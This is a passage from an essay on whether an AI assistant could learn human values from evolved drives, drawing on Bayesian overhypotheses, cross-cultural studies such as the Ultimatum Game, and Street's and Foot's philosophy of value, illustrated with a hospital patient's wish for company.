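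An AI could also learn how much people vary instead of assuming it. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) illustrates this with bags of marbles. The model first observes 20 bags, each either all black or all white. When it draws one black marble from a new bag, it predicts that nearly all the others are black. If the earlier bags were mixed, it can infer much less from one marble. In the hospital, "four in ten" might mean that people differ within every family, or that some whole families want company and others don't. In the second case, the assistant could learn a lot about a patient's preference from her sister's. Kemp and colleagues still had to set the top level of their model in advance, but its predictions didn't depend much on that setting.

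Counting who has a value also leaves out how strongly they hold it. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Most gave some weight to the stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. So most of them cared about strangers, but knowing that would be a poor guide to what they chose when helping a stranger cost them money.

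The model that best matched the predictions started from a guess about people in general and revised it after each choice. The participants' starting guesses were right about self-interest but wrong about inequality. They expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but choosers minded being ahead more. A designer who wrote the list of drives from common sense could easily make the same mistake.

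### Common ground

If nearly everyone holds a value, it is reasonable to guess that a stranger holds it, but not everyone in a group may share it. If 95 per cent of people hold a value, the chance that ten people picked at random all hold it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A claim about what all of humanity has in common therefore requires something stronger than typicality.

Tooby and Cosmides expect complex adaptations to be universal because sexual reproduction would break them up if the necessary genes varied much from person to person. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who writes about the risks of AI, concluded that any complex machinery in the human mind must be universal. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, explains how such machinery begins to evolve. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, selection can't favour B much until A is common. He allows only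 one exception, that the two sexes may differ where selection has pushed them in opposite directions.

Yudkowsky used the argument partly to warn people about AI. Everyone they meet feels joy and anger, so they take these emotions for granted and expect them in machines that evolution never shaped.

One of the readers who objected to the essay pointed out that gene B can still spread if only a fifth of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm without it. Selection can also maintain several types in one species when each does best while it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides accept that this happens, but they argue that a single genetic switch or a cue from the environment would have to select between the types, because reproduction would scramble any larger set of genes. They also accept that people can inherit different settings of the same mechanism, so some may be born with a "shorter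 fuse" even if everyone has a mechanism for aggression.

A bigger limitation is that the argument doesn't apply to ideas people pass on to one another, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. Yudkowsky himself mentioned this in the comments. People get many of the things they value, such as a religion or a profession, from one another.

*The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009) presents the best-known evidence of cultural variation. One of its main examples is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In industrialised societies, people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent and often refuse less than about 30 per cent. Some researchers took this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. But when others ran the game in 23 small-scale societies, they found that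 in some, people made low offers and nobody refused them. In a version where the second player can't refuse, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. Offers tended to be higher in societies that were more involved in markets and where more people belonged to a world religion.

Players in different places may have understood the game differently, which would explain some of the variation without any difference in values. Henrich and colleagues also expect humans to share a great deal, but they argue that psychologists can't yet tell which traits are shared, because a survey of leading journals found that 96 per cent of study participants came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12 per cent of the world's population. De Block (2022) notes in *Culture and Cognitive Science* that cognitive science concentrated on the universal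 features of minds for much of its history. Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their review because researchers already expect those to vary.

The two sides contradict each other less than it seems. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish "innate" psychology, the mechanisms everyone shares, from "manifest" psychology, the traits those mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. They expect manifest psychology to vary, so low offers among the Tsimane are consistent with their view.

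This reconciliation doesn't help a mediator much. Suppose two business partners share a mechanism for detecting unfair treatment, but one grew up expecting half of any profit and the other a tenth. The shared mechanism may be what makes them angry with each other. Common ground has to be something they both want, and a universal mechanism doesn't guarantee that.

A bias that everyone starts with may not be common ground among adults either. Henrich and colleagues describe experiments on how people remember where things are. Gorillas, orangutans, chimpanzees, bonobos and four-year-old German children all preferred to locate objects by the surroundings rather than by their own left and right. So did eight-year-olds and adults among the Hai//om, a foraging people in Namibia, but Dutch eight-year-olds and adults preferred left and right. The researchers concluded that humans share an innate preference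 with other apes, but that language and custom can override it.

### What people will want in new conditions

Suppose researchers found that sick people wanted visitors in every society they studied. That would be strong evidence of typicality, and the desire would look highly invariant. But in all those societies, visitors were the only company that could hold a conversation. The finding would be very little help in predicting what patients will want when a machine can talk to them all night, just as the flat part of a reaction norm doesn't show where it starts to slope.

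Past invariance sometimes supports predictions about new conditions. Tooby and Cosmides point out that development responds to some features of the environment and ignores the rest. Diet can make a female ant a worker or a queen, but no diet will make her a dog, and guitar music doesn't affect her growth. If we know which features a mechanism responds to, we can predict what it will do in a new environment where those features are unchanged.

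It is hard to know which features matter. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari saw no illusion. Marshall Segall and his colleagues, who collected these data in the 1960s, suggested that growing up among the square corners of modern buildings trains people to see the lines as unequal. If they were right, a psychologist who had studied vision only in places without such buildings would have had no reason to predict the illusion.

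Canalization gives a little more assurance than invariance alone, because something actively protects the outcome. But selection could produce protection only against disturbances our ancestors met, which didn't include conversation with machines.

People also want many things for the sake of other things, and those wants can disappear when conditions change. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, doesn't capture how one want depends on another. It can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values the vaccination because she doesn't want flu. If flu died out, a system that had learned only how much she valued each outcome might keep booking her vaccinations.

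The hospital patients could have similarly hidden reasons. One may want visitors because she is lonely, another because they bring news, and a third because nurses take more care when her son is watching. All three behave alike today, but a talking machine might satisfy the first, would probably satisfy the second, and would be no use to the third.

A list of drives could help if it identified what people want for its own sake, since those wants should outlast any particular way of satisfying them. But people also come to want learned things for their own sake, such as playing the cello well, and the object of a drive can change. To predict what the lonely patient will want, the assistant needs to know whether conversation can relieve her loneliness or only human company can, and it can't infer that from the drive being innate.

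### What deserves respect

Even if the desire for company were universal, unlearned, canalized and an adaptation, the assistant would still need a reason to satisfy it. A desire to dominate other people might have all four properties too, and few people would want an AI to promote it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a related point about universality. If a moral view were contrary to human nature, no human could hold it, so human nature can't show which side of a moral disagreement is wrong.

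People nearly everywhere think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and that they should repay kindness. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Sharon Street, 2006) argues that natural selection explains these judgments well, since creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, we would probably think differently about infanticide.

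Street argues against realists, who hold that some things are valuable independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. If selection had nothing to do with those independent truths, then our evolved values could match them only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. The realist can answer that selection favoured people who recognised the truth about value. Street replies with a simpler explanation. Caring for children led people to raise more of them, and would have done so whether or not the care was correct.

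If she is right, an AI can't treat a value's evolutionary success as evidence that the value is correct by some independent standard. Her argument doesn't discredit evolved values either. She thinks things are valuable because creatures value them, and that even pain is bad partly because the sufferer is inclined to take it as bad. On this view, a patient's loneliness matters because the patient minds it, and it would matter just as much if the patient had learned to mind it.

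Some philosophers do connect human good with human nature. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* explains the version that Philippa Foot developed from Michael Thompson's work. An oak needs deep roots to live as oaks do, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Foot thought that virtues such as justice play a similar part in human life. If she was right, the assistant can't work out what is good for patients just from what they ask for. A patient who has no friends and doesn't mind may still be missing part of a good human life.

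On Foot's view, though, the assistant has little use for a list of drives. Her view starts from statements such as "bobcats breed in the spring", which describe how a kind of creature characteristically lives. They aren't statistical claims, and they can be true even though some bobcats don't breed. They aren't about learning or the history of selection either.

Critics have used evolutionary science to supply the details of the human case, with unpleasant results. Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that people value dominance too much for any kind of justice, and Chrisoula Andreou notes that sociobiologists have proposed evolutionary functions for mothers killing infants of the unwanted sex. Other scholars dispute some of this science. Sascha Settegast suggests that the early critics misread Foot as wanting to reduce ethics to biology. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’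 Heel*, add that she never claimed people's other obligations follow from an obligation to be good human beings.

Micah Lott replies to the critics that humans characteristically live by practical reason, so finding out what is good for them requires an understanding of good reasons, which empirical science can't supply. Moosavi thinks this brings Foot's view into line with ordinary morality but makes it unclear why anyone should still call it naturalistic. Jessy Jordan accepts that facts about what is typical can't supply Foot's standard, but doesn't consider this a serious problem. So even the philosophers who base human good on human nature would expect the assistant to use moral judgment and not rely on the list alone.

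The best defence of the list is the more modest one that Sarma and Hay want mammalian values only as a starting point for an AI to revise. Street's view gives some support to starting this way. She holds that everyone begins with a "starting fund" of values, many of them shaped by evolution, and can test each value only against the others. On the kind of view she describes, a man who thinks he owes less to outsiders is mistaken if making his values consistent with one another and with the facts would lead him to give up that opinion. On this view, an evolved drive can be a reasonable place to begin even though its origin doesn't justify it.

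But Street has a different kind of revision in mind from Sarma and Hay. An AI that watches a smoker will revise its model until it correctly predicts that she will light another cigarette. If she reflected on her health and her children, she might decide she would rather not want one. The first kind of revision makes the model more accurate, but only the second bears on what the AI should help her do. An AI that relied on observation alone could become very good at predicting people's cravings without learning what they would want on reflection.

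Street's starting fund also includes everything else a person values, however they came to value it. Suppose a patient is frightened before an operation and wants her family near her, but also wants to be alone to pray. The desire for family may be innate, and she certainly learned the desire to pray alone from her religion. That difference gives the assistant no reason to favor the desire for family. If she has thought it over and asks for an hour alone, the assistant should keep her family out of the room.
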